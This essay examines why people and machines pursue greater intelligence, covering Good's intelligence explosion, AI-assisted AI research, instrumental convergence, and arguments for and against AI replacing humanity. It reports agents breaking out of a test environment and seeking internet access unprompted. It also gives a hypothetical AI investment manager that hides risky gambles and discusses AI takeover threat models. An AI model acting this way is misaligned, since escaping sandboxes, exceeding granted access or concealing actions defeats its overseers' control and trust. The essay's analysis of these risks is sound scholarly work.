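Like intelligence, money and electricity are useful for almost any goal, and people want them for uses they haven't thought of yet. Misers come to value money for itself, and people could come to value intelligence the same way, but the argument doesn't depend on this. It shows only that everyone with a goal has some reason to want more intelligence, not that the reason is strong. Everyone with a goal also has a reason to want more electricity, but few people would pay ten times the current price to get it.

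More intelligence can also be worth buying without making anyone better off overall. If one side in a lawsuit gets a brilliant AI lawyer, its chances improve, and the other side then has a strong reason to get one too. Once both have one, their chances may be the same as before, but both have larger bills. Such contests add to the demand for intelligence without helping to "solve everything else".

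### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Intelligence can also be used to build better AI. The statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued in an IBM lecture that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one (*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, 1959). Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

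I. J. Good gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

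Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out its ending, where Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to leave out the first sentence of Good's paper, where he claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early. In 1998, Good wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

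Good's argument gives people a reason to want intelligence that a dishwasher or a telescope could never give, because some of what they buy can go into making more of it. But it doesn't prove that there will be an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by *g* points on some scale of ability, and each later improvement is *r* times the one before. If *r* is below one, the total improvement is

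$$g + gr + gr^2 + \cdots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

If the first improvement, *g*, is 10 points and the ratio of each improvement to the one before, *r*, is 0.5, the improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. If *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit, and the improvements come faster and faster if cleverer machines also finish their designs sooner. A cleverer designer raises *r*, while the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems lowers it. Good's definition doesn't establish which effect is larger. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so he underestimated how hard it would be to build the first one.

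### How much AI research AI does now

AI doesn't have to be ultraintelligent to help with AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

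Claude is best at experiments with a fixed goal. In one regular test, it has to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. It averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

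OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieved. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

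METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated how much all this speeds up progress at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. The abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which suggests that *r* has not yet fallen far, but it could only observe one company over about a year.

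Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that nothing else becomes a bottleneck. Developers now produce eight times as much code but make only about twice the progress, so most of the extra code is not turning into better models. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

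The leading companies want to go further. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The next stage is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach that stage safely and that a rapid version may not be worth pursuing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he strongly expected the current speed of progress to be sustainable into recursive self-improvement, and called for "extreme caution". *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) observes that the companies are warning about self-improving AI while working to build it.

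Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, argue for a different aim in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want to build AI that is good at doing research with people, so that both improve together, which they think is safer and easier to achieve. This would still use intelligence to produce more intelligence, so it changes who takes part in Good's loop but does not remove the incentive behind it.

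### Would machines want more intelligence too?

If intelligence helps with almost any goal, it should help with a machine's goals as well. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for what he calls instrumental convergence: some aims are useful steps towards so many final goals that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, acquiring resources, and improving one's own reasoning and knowledge, which he calls cognitive enhancement. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would not value intelligence for its own sake, but greater intelligence could help it find a better method and calculate more digits.

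The claim assumes that the agent has goals and chooses actions because they serve those goals. The agent must also be able to improve itself, notice that it can, and expect to gain more than it gives up. Bostrom gives several cases where it might not. Information that will never change a decision is worthless to an agent that wants it only as a means, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. His best example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain.

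Bostrom also argues that agents have reason to protect their current goals. An AI might therefore choose not to enhance itself if it could not be sure that the improved version would share its goals. He is most confident that an agent would seek greater intelligence when its goals are nearly unlimited and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. An agent with a limited task, such as booking a flight, would gain very little from making itself more intelligent.

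How common enhancement would be therefore depends on the goals agents actually have, and we can't learn those by counting all possible goals. Developers choose the tasks they train agents on, and many profitable tasks, such as increasing a firm's sales, have no natural end. That makes Bostrom's claim more plausible for commercial agents than for agents with goals picked at random.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 provides some evidence. The company gave agents test tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that hundreds of the agents broke out of their test environment. Some also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. Nobody had told them to do that, so it fits Bostrom's account well, although the agents were seeking access and information rather than trying to make themselves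 more intelligent.

### Berglas's argument from selection

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, reaches a similar conclusion mainly from natural selection, which doesn't require any machine to reason about what it needs. An AI that gets more hardware can run more of its own intelligence on it, which helps it get still more hardware and defend what it has. Over time, the systems that do this are the ones that remain. Berglas also gives a version of Bostrom's argument, that controlling one's environment helps with almost any other goal.

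Suppose two AI systems start with equal amounts of hardware. The first puts its gains into growth and doubles its hardware every year. The second uses more of its gains for its other goals and grows by 50% a year. After ten years the first has 1,024 times its original hardware and the second has about 58 times, so the first controls about 95% of the total. The second made no mistake and may have achieved all its goals. Someone who looked only at the result would still conclude that AI systems mostly pursue growth.

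This argument needs different assumptions from Bostrom's: that systems vary in how much they tend to expand, that they keep that tendency as they grow or copy themselves, that intelligence helps them win hardware, and that no outside authority stops them. For the slower system to disappear rather than merely become a small minority, it must also compete with the faster one for the same limited resources.

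Berglas admits that part of his reasoning is a tautology, since survivors are by definition the ones that survived. It doesn't follow that the survivors are the most intelligent, as sea squirts have been around for some 500 million years and bacteria for much longer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) accepts that either people or machines will end up as the most intelligent beings on Earth, because a species with even a slight edge over a close competitor tends to replace it. But it agrees with the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's objection that a machine trying to improve itself into a world power would have to outpace the whole world economy, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most people do.

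For now, people allocate the hardware. A company gives more computers to a model that customers pay for and retires one that they don't, so selection favours models that are useful, cheap and reasonably obedient. It favours intelligence only as far as buyers want it. Berglas expects people to create the competitive pressure by using AI to beat rival companies, politicians and countries. That part of his argument already describes the AI industry fairly well. Machines could evict one another from computers, as he pictures, only if people first lost control of the hardware.

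### When more intelligence is poor value

Cheaper models are good enough for many tasks. Suppose a shop uses AI to sort customers' emails, and each mistake costs it 50 cents. A small model gets 97% right and costs a tenth of a cent per email, while a better one gets 99% right and costs three cents. The better model saves one cent per email in mistakes but costs 2.9 cents more. If a mistake cost $100, as it might in a hospital, the better model would save $2 per email, far more than the extra 2.9 cents.

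Other tasks lack something that intelligence can't replace. Hassabis looks for three features in a scientific problem before applying current AI techniques to it: a huge number of possibilities to search, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three, but the data consisted of about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years with expensive equipment. Without that work, a cleverer program would have had much less to learn from.

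Energy and permission can be scarce too. Anthropic lists electricity and the pace of chip manufacturing among the things that might slow AI. It also notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows. A railway company might find the best route in an afternoon and then spend ten years getting the landowners' consent.

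### A drug that takes five years to test

Imagine a company that wants a drug to prevent heart attacks in people with a particular disease. It has to follow patients for five years to see whether the drug works. Existing data leave four possible causes of the disease equally likely, and only a trial can show which is right. The company can afford only one trial, so even a perfectly designed drug has a 25% chance of success.

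A successful drug is worth $5 billion, less $200 million for each year until the trial ends. The company can use no AI or choose one of three systems. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of the trial because it is the same in every row:

| AI system | Cost of the AI | Research before the trial | Chance of success | Expected value of the drug | Value minus cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
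| None | $0 | 4 years | 10% | $320 million | $320 million |
| Basic | $20 million | 1 year | 20% | $760 million | $740 million |
| Advanced | $100 million | 3 months | 24% | $948 million | $848 million |
| Best available | $200 million | 1 week | 25% | $999 million | $799 million |

The basic system is worth much more than it costs, and the advanced one is worth its higher price. The best system costs another $100 million but adds only $51 million in expected value, so the company should not buy it. Even an infinitely intelligent system could raise the expected value only to $1 billion, because it would still have to guess the cause and wait five years for the result.

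At this point the company would gain far more from experiments. If it could raise the money to test a drug for each of the four causes at once, the advanced system's chance of success would rise from 24% to 96%, and the expected value to about $3.8 billion. That would justify three more trials at $300 million each.

A cleverer system might also find a way round the limit, for example by discovering a substance in the blood that predicts heart attacks, so that a trial could finish in one year. At the advanced system's chance of success, that would add $192 million. But regulators would want evidence that the substance predicts heart attacks, and collecting it could take years unless earlier trials had measured the substance. A simulator that accurately predicted a drug's effects on people would help even more. Hassabis has wanted for over twenty years to build a simulated cell, though he describes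 it as hugely complex.

The limit also applies to one drug, not to the whole company. If the extra $100 million covered the use of the best system on ten similar projects, the company would gain about $510 million. This partly restores the argument for general intelligence, since a system that is no longer profitable on one task may still be profitable on others.

### When a cleverer machine serves its owner worse

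A person's intelligence normally serves that person's goals, but a machine's intelligence may not serve its owner's goals. Good allowed for this in his condition about docility, as did Wiener in his warning about clever slaves. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which intermediate aims would help it, and these could include aims its owner would forbid. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

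Suppose an investor has $1 million and a choice of two AI managers. The first reliably earns 6% a year, or $60,000. The second is more intelligent and usually earns 8%, but each year there is a 3% chance that it takes a hidden gamble to meet its target and loses everything. Its expected return is 0.97 × $80,000 − 0.03 × $1,000,000, or about $48,000, so the investor should prefer the less intelligent manager. Until a gamble fails, however, the investor will see only returns of 6% and 8%, and will probably choose the second manager.

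## Whether greater intelligence is good in itself

An investor who hires a clever manager wants better returns, and would be just as happy with a dull manager who earned them. Other people seem to want intelligence whatever it leads to. Someone who calls intelligence an end in itself could be making any of three claims:

- People treat intelligence as an end. They keep pursuing it even when it serves no further purpose.
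- People value intelligence as an end. They believe the world is better for containing it.
- Intelligence is worth valuing as an end.

A programmer might spend every weekend raising a model's test score while admitting that the score doesn't matter, so she treats it as an end without valuing it. Her neighbour might believe that brilliant machines would make the universe better, yet do nothing to help create them. Psychologists could learn a lot about both people, but whether the neighbour is right is a question for ethics.

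### Mill on the love of money

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill explained how people come to want a means for its own sake. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people at first want it only for what it will buy. But because it helps them get many things they enjoy, they come to associate it with pleasure, until having it pleases them in itself. Mill observed that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade.

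Mill believed that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain how a miser could want money for its own sake. He answered that money had become part of the miser's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. He thought the love of power and fame grew in much the same way, although these also give some immediate pleasure. He accepted such desires as long as they did more good than harm.

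Intelligence could easily become an end in the same way as money, since it helps with almost as many goals. A girl whose teachers praise her for being clever may win a scholarship and then a good job, and end up admiring cleverness even in people who do nothing with it. Mill's account therefore makes it likely that some people want intelligence for its own sake.

It is unclear whether Mill gives people a reason to value intelligence for its own sake. He argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. The usual objection is that "visible" means that people can see a thing, while "desirable" means that it deserves to be desired, and people desire some things that don't deserve it, such as revenge and cigarettes. Even on Mill's own terms, intelligence would be good in itself only as part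 of somebody's happiness. He also warned that what people do from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good", so pursuing intelligence out of habit would not show that it is good in itself.

### Benchmark scores and rankings

AI developers test their models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks, and outsiders use the results to rank the models. A score is at first a means of learning what a model can do. Because high scores tend to bring customers, funding and praise from colleagues, a developer could come to enjoy them for their own sake, as Mill's miser enjoys his money.

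Unlike a miser's coins, which his heirs can still spend, a test score can lose its usefulness because people pursue it too hard. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right, and its developer then trains it on the correct answers to the other 300. It may now score close to 100% on that test but would still get only about 70% on new questions, so buyers can no longer use the score to choose a model.

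Rankings are more like fame than money, because models can't all be first the way people can all become richer. A high rank also keeps bringing in customers, so it's hard to tell whether a company wants it for its own sake. Spending millions to raise a score the company could never publish or learn anything from would be better evidence that it does.

Even a company that loves high scores for their own sake might not care whether its model is any more intelligent, just as a miser who loves coins need not love the bread they could buy. Hong found that a top-ranked model can still fall short at office work. That would disappoint a developer who valued intelligence for itself, but not one who only wanted to be first.

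### People who welcome successors

Some people would accept more intelligent beings replacing humanity, which is better evidence that they value intelligence as an end. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) expected that by about 2010 there would be truly smart machines that cost less to make and maintain than people, worked better in space and improved much faster. He wrote that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe." He suggested that people rejoice, because they live on only through their children and their culture, and the machines would make that culture more robust. He added that the machines would carry the information in human minds and genes, and could recreate a human community if the occasion arose.

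Moravec mostly wanted human culture to survive, which is not the same as valuing intelligence for itself. He argued that a country that gave up technological progress would fall to its rivals, and that if all humans gave it up, a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually destroy humanity. He also admitted that some people would resent "being upstaged by our creations". For them he imagined a robot surgeon that replaced a brain with a computer program piece by piece, so the patient could join the machines. He seems to treat mind as a goal only near the end, when he pictures a civilisation that spreads out from the sun "converting non-life into mind".

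The AI researcher Hugo de Garis went further in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect", or artificial intellect, would be a godlike machine vastly more intelligent than any person. De Garis expected a dispute over whether to build artilects to cause a war that would kill billions of people, but he still leaned towards the Cosmists, his name for the people who wanted to build them. Someone who would accept that many deaths to create a new kind of mind values it as more than a useful tool.

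Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, is the most prominent living defender of succession. According to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he described "the prize" as understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, more intelligent beings. In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the universe's inevitable next big step and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

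Other recent statements are harder to interpret. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. The metaphor suggests that, but Musk didn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

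Some people expect machines to take over but do not welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI but called it "not my preferred outcome". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support handing control to an AI. Some of them may support it only because they expect an AI to govern well, so the estimate does not measure how many value intelligence for itself.

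### The argument for successors

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons: humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that succession would be good. Everyone's death is inevitable too, and few people celebrate it. Sutton acknowledged that some forms of succession would be better than others, and he offered separate reasons to be proud. Together with Moravec's, they suggest roughly the following argument:

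1. Intelligence is valuable wherever it occurs, and more of it is better.
2. Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
3. Nothing about human biology makes people irreplaceable.
4. The machines would be our offspring, so their achievements would continue ours.
5. What the universe gained from them would outweigh the loss of humanity.

If so, creating these machines would be an achievement even if they replaced us.

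The claim that machines can far surpass people looks much more plausible now than when Moravec made it. Sutton defended the claim about biology in a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He may be right about DNA, but people who don't want to die usually care about going on living and seeing their children grow up, not about their DNA.

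Patel challenged the claim about offspring. He said we would be alarmed to learn that future generations would be Nazis, even though the Nazis were human, so being related to our successors is not a good enough reason to give them power. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present is "pretty bad". Patel replied that someone who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks were planning. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values, but agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because replacing people who object would not be voluntary.

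Sutton supports the claim that intelligence is valuable wherever it occurs by appealing to what he calls "the point of view of the universe". He describes a progression from dust to stars, from planets to life, and now from living things that copy themselves to beings that others design. This may well be a major transition, but the universe has no point of view from which to value it. The judgment that designed minds are better than dust is Sutton's own, and a person who thinks children are better than designed minds has just as much right to attribute that view to the universe.

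### Intelligence with bad or pointless goals

Kant opposed the first premise in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*. He argued that only a good will is good without qualification, and that intelligence and other talents can become "extremely bad and mischievous" in someone whose will is not good. For example, a more intelligent poisoner might kill more people before getting caught.

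A defender of intelligence could reply that the brilliance is still good in itself, and that the murders are a separate evil that outweighs it. It is harder to answer Kant's further point that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and also "directly makes him more abominable in our eyes". If the same is true of intelligence, it makes the poisoner worse even before we count his victims, whereas the defender has to insist that the poisoner is at least better in one respect than his stupid rival.

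Kant called intelligence good and desirable in many respects, so his view allows that it might be good in itself in someone with a good will. He also held that moral law applies to every rational being, not only to humans, so a machine that truly acted from duty would have the same moral worth as a person who did.

People who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI, often called successionists, can reply that the machines would be morally better than us as well as more intelligent. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) defines successionists as people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. But this reply bases the argument on the value of goodness instead of intelligence, and it requires some reason to think that the machines would be good.

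Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that such an intelligent mind would realise that counting sand is pointless. According to David Hume, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so an agent could believe that counting sand was pointless and still want to do it. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override the belief. And even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the ability to understand them.

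A successionist could define intelligence more broadly, to include wisdom about what is worth doing. A sand-counter would then not be very intelligent. But benchmarks and profits mostly reward the narrower skill that Bostrom describes, so the AI industry could produce a lot of intelligence in his sense without producing a worthy successor.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that pointless goals are likely. In 2012, he thought an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, from which the models learn at least something about those values. Still, anyone who would be sorry to see humanity replaced by AIs that count grains of sand already accepts that intelligence alone is not enough.

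### Experience and flourishing

Many people think what matters is how life feels to those who live it. On this view, if machines feel nothing, a universe containing only machines would be worthless, however intelligent they were. Nobody knows whether a machine could feel anything, so relying on the fifth premise is risky.

Suppose humanity's future has a value of 1, and a future of machines without experiences has a value of 0. The expected value of replacing humanity is then the chance that the machines have experiences multiplied by the value of their future if they do. If that chance is 10% and their future would be five times as good as ours, the expected value is 0.5, so replacement is worse than keeping humanity. If their future would be 1,000 times as good, the expected value is 100. A successionist can therefore seriously doubt that the machines would be conscious and still favour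 replacement, as long as the possible gain is large enough.

But if people and machines could coexist without conflict, the expected value would be 1 + *cv*, which is always higher, so the case for replacement depends on there not being room for both. Moravec thought there might not be, since intelligent machines would be "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". If he was right, anyone who builds them is risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Most of us would not let a landlord kill a family to make room for a happier one, and it is hard to see why the same act would be acceptable on a larger scale.

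Other critics care about flourishing, which means living well as the kind of being one is. For a person, this includes friendship, love and raising children as well as thinking. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that talk of "superhuman" AI implicitly erases what is most important about being human. A machine that beats a father at every test may still not do what he does when he comforts his daughter. Sutton would call this view human-centric, and he might add that machines could have forms of flourishing we can't imagine. If they could, we would have a reason to value their lives alongside ours, but that wouldn't be a reason to rank all lives by intelligence.

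### The eugenics criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the origins of this ideal, in a paper that Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the push for AGI to the eugenics movement, whose members tried to improve the human "stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists also developed transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism and six related ideologies now drive the race to build AGI, and that many supporters of these ideologies share the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and obsession with IQ. They accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views.

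*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) applies the comparison to the investor Peter Thiel. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated before saying yes, then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres points out that this is more radical than the aims of the old eugenicists, who wanted to favour certain groups within the human species.

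The history does not settle whether the ideal is right, since bad people can have true ideas, and an idea's later supporters may be good people who don't know its past. Transhumanists also reply that they reject the old movement's coercion and prejudice. Gebru and Torres doubt that some of them do, but prejudiced people can still make sound arguments.

A more serious problem with the first premise is that if more intelligence makes a being more valuable, a person with an IQ of 130 would seem to be worth more than one with an IQ of 80, as many eugenicists believed. A successionist could avoid this by saying that everyone above some threshold of intelligence counts equally. But then a superintelligence would count no more than a person, and the argument for replacing people with it would fail. The successionist could also say that intelligence improves the universe without giving intelligent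 beings greater rights. That avoids ranking people, but people would still have a right not to be killed for the universe's benefit.

Sutton can answer the charge of discrimination by making the same charge against his critics. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has cautioned against giving AI agents an inferior status. If machines can suffer and hope, it would be prejudiced to ignore them because they are made of silicon. But this is an argument for treating machines and humans as equals, which does not entitle either to replace the other.

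Torres has since complained that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes successionists, who want to build separate beings that displace us, from the many others in Silicon Valley who want to become superhuman themselves. Sam Altman, for example, has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised after his death. Torres argues that ordinary people would soon die out in either case, because the new beings would find them useless and in the way. People who want to merge with machines may sincerely disagree with this prediction. Their wish is also weaker evidence that they value intelligence for its own sake, since someone who wants to upload his own mind may mainly want to avoid dying.

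### A machine that nobody uses

Imagine a machine far more intelligent than all of humanity. It could cure any curable disease and prove any provable theorem, but it feels nothing and cares about nothing, so it would act only if someone gave it a task. Nobody ever will, because it formed by an extremely unlikely accident in a distant galaxy where nobody will find it. Is a universe that contains this machine better than one that has an ordinary rock in its place?

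These details rule out other reasons to value the machine. If someone could find it, it might be useful or give them pleasure. If people had built it, it would be their achievement, which may be much of what Sutton is proud of. Without these reasons, it is hard to name anything good that the machine adds to the world. Mill would say it adds nothing, since it is no part of anyone's happiness. Kant wrote that a good will would still shine "like a jewel" even if it achieved nothing, but the machine has no will.

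A defender could say that the machine understands the universe, and that understanding is good in itself. But an encyclopedia in a sealed vault also contains many truths, and few people would think a second copy made the universe better. The defender could also ask how much we would give up for the machine to exist. Someone who would not accept even one stranger's headache in exchange must think the machine has tiny or zero value.

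Our intuitions about intelligence without feelings may be unreliable. Every highly intelligent being we have met also has feelings, so we may be unable to imagine one without them. Something worthless alone can also improve a whole, as salt improves soup. We can test for this by comparing two imaginary villages where people are equally kind and happy and live equally long. People in the first village understand why the stars shine but never use the knowledge, while people in the second have never wondered. Many people would think life is slightly better in the first village. If they are right, understanding is worth something in itself to a being that can care about it, and a machine that could care might have far more understanding than we do. But nobody would think this entitled the first village to take over the second and get rid of its people.

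## Whether the pursuit will continue

Since so many different motives lead people to build more capable AI, some conclude that nothing will stop it. The usual argument goes like this:

- More capable AI is possible.
- At least one company or state that is able to build it would gain by doing so.
- Nobody is both able and willing to stop all of them.
- So someone will build it.

The conclusion is hard to refute because it has no date. Suppose governments ban some kind of AI, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone evades the ban and builds it. The chance that nobody has built it after 50 years is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance that nobody has built it is about 61%. A ban could therefore delay the AI by several decades even if it eventually fails.

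### Chan and colleagues' five factors

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, make one of the fullest cases that development will continue. They are concerned with systems that pursue goals over long periods and affect the world directly, with few instructions about how to do it. They expect companies and states to build more of these for five reasons:

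- **Profit.** Such systems need less human work and may find solutions that people would miss. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match that included an apparently confusing 37th move.
- **Military advantage.** Armed forces may expect to beat enemies who wait for human decisions, and one country's purchase may push others to follow.
- **Curiosity and prestige.** Researchers want recognition, companies want to attract the best scientists, and governments want to display what their countries can do.
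- **Few legal barriers.** In 2023 the rules that existed or were planned mostly covered particular uses of AI.
- **Emergence.** Systems may become more capable of acting on their own as a side effect of general improvements.

Chan and colleagues say only that these factors together make the outcome more likely. The first three are incentives. Emergence can happen without anyone wanting agents, but it would stop if nobody paid to train better models. Their point about law is the most outdated. They saw no clear possibility of regulation in the near future, but by 2026 the American government was influencing which models companies could release.

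They also considered whether frequent failures would put buyers off. They thought hype and heavy investment would outweigh this, since companies had often deployed systems that didn't work well. The industry's turn to agents in 2025 suggests they were right.

### Chalmers on motivation

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what could prevent the intelligence explosion Good described. Machines might prove unable to keep designing better machines. They might improve at one thing, such as programming, without improving at anything else people care about. Or people and machines might be able to go further but not do so. Chalmers thought this last obstacle was the most serious.

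Even if people become able to build general-purpose artificial intelligence, a war, a terrible accident or a shortage of energy or money might stop them. Most people might also lose the wish to build it as the prospect drew closer, or some might prevent others from doing so by legal, financial or military means. The machines themselves might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them unwilling or because they saw no benefit in it.

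Chalmers thought motivation was the factor most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, but he found it far from obvious that it would. He doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he put the question to cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the military would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This was an informal discussion, not a statement of policy, but President Trump's 2026 remarks about winning AI follow the same reasoning.

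A general loss of enthusiasm would not be enough to end the pursuit if a few people kept theirs, but those few would need help. A leading system requires a great deal of money, scarce chips and skilled engineers, so reluctance among investors, chipmakers and staff could stop a project even if its founder were still keen. The number of people who would have to be unwilling for the pursuit to end therefore depends on how much the work costs.

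### Is more capable AI possible?

Chalmers argued that human-level AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Someone could reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too long to copy. Chalmers also argued that people could probably go beyond the human level, because the likely methods can be improved. Engineers who build a mind through machine learning can improve the learning program, whereas parents can't refine the way they produce intelligent children to get a genius.

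Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. It is less certain that progress will continue to a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, since each improvement may be harder than the last and investors could lose patience first. A slump would delay the work, as the collapse of expert systems did in the 1980s. After that collapse, researchers started again when hardware became cheaper.

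### Does the builder gain?

Whether a builder gains depends partly on the harm it expects to suffer itself. Let *G* be its gain from building, *H* its loss in a catastrophe, and *ε* the amount by which its own project raises the chance of one. It has reason to build if

$$G > \varepsilon H$$

Suppose a company's leaders value success at 1 and would suffer a loss of 100 in a catastrophe. If nobody else is building, their project adds five percentage points to the risk, for an expected loss of 5, so they should hold back. If rivals are building much the same thing anyway, the project might add only 0.2 points, for an expected loss of 0.2, so they should build. Every company can reason this way, and all of them then face a risk of at least 5%, which means each has an expected loss of at least 5 for a gain of 1.

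A company's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $100 billion. If the company is worth $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation earlier in 2026, its owners' expected loss is only about $8.5 billion. A project expected to earn them $20 billion would still be attractive to them, even though other people would bear most of the expected damage. Making companies liable would help with smaller accidents, but it could not correct this incentive unless they also had to carry insurance or get permission beforehand.

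So not everyone able to build general-purpose AI would gain from it. But the pursuit will continue if even one builder goes ahead, and builders disagree about the danger. If ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of concluding that a project is safe and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member of a group decides for all of them. The figure is lower for real companies, whose judgements are not independent because they read the same research and hire from one another.

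### Cloning and biological weapons

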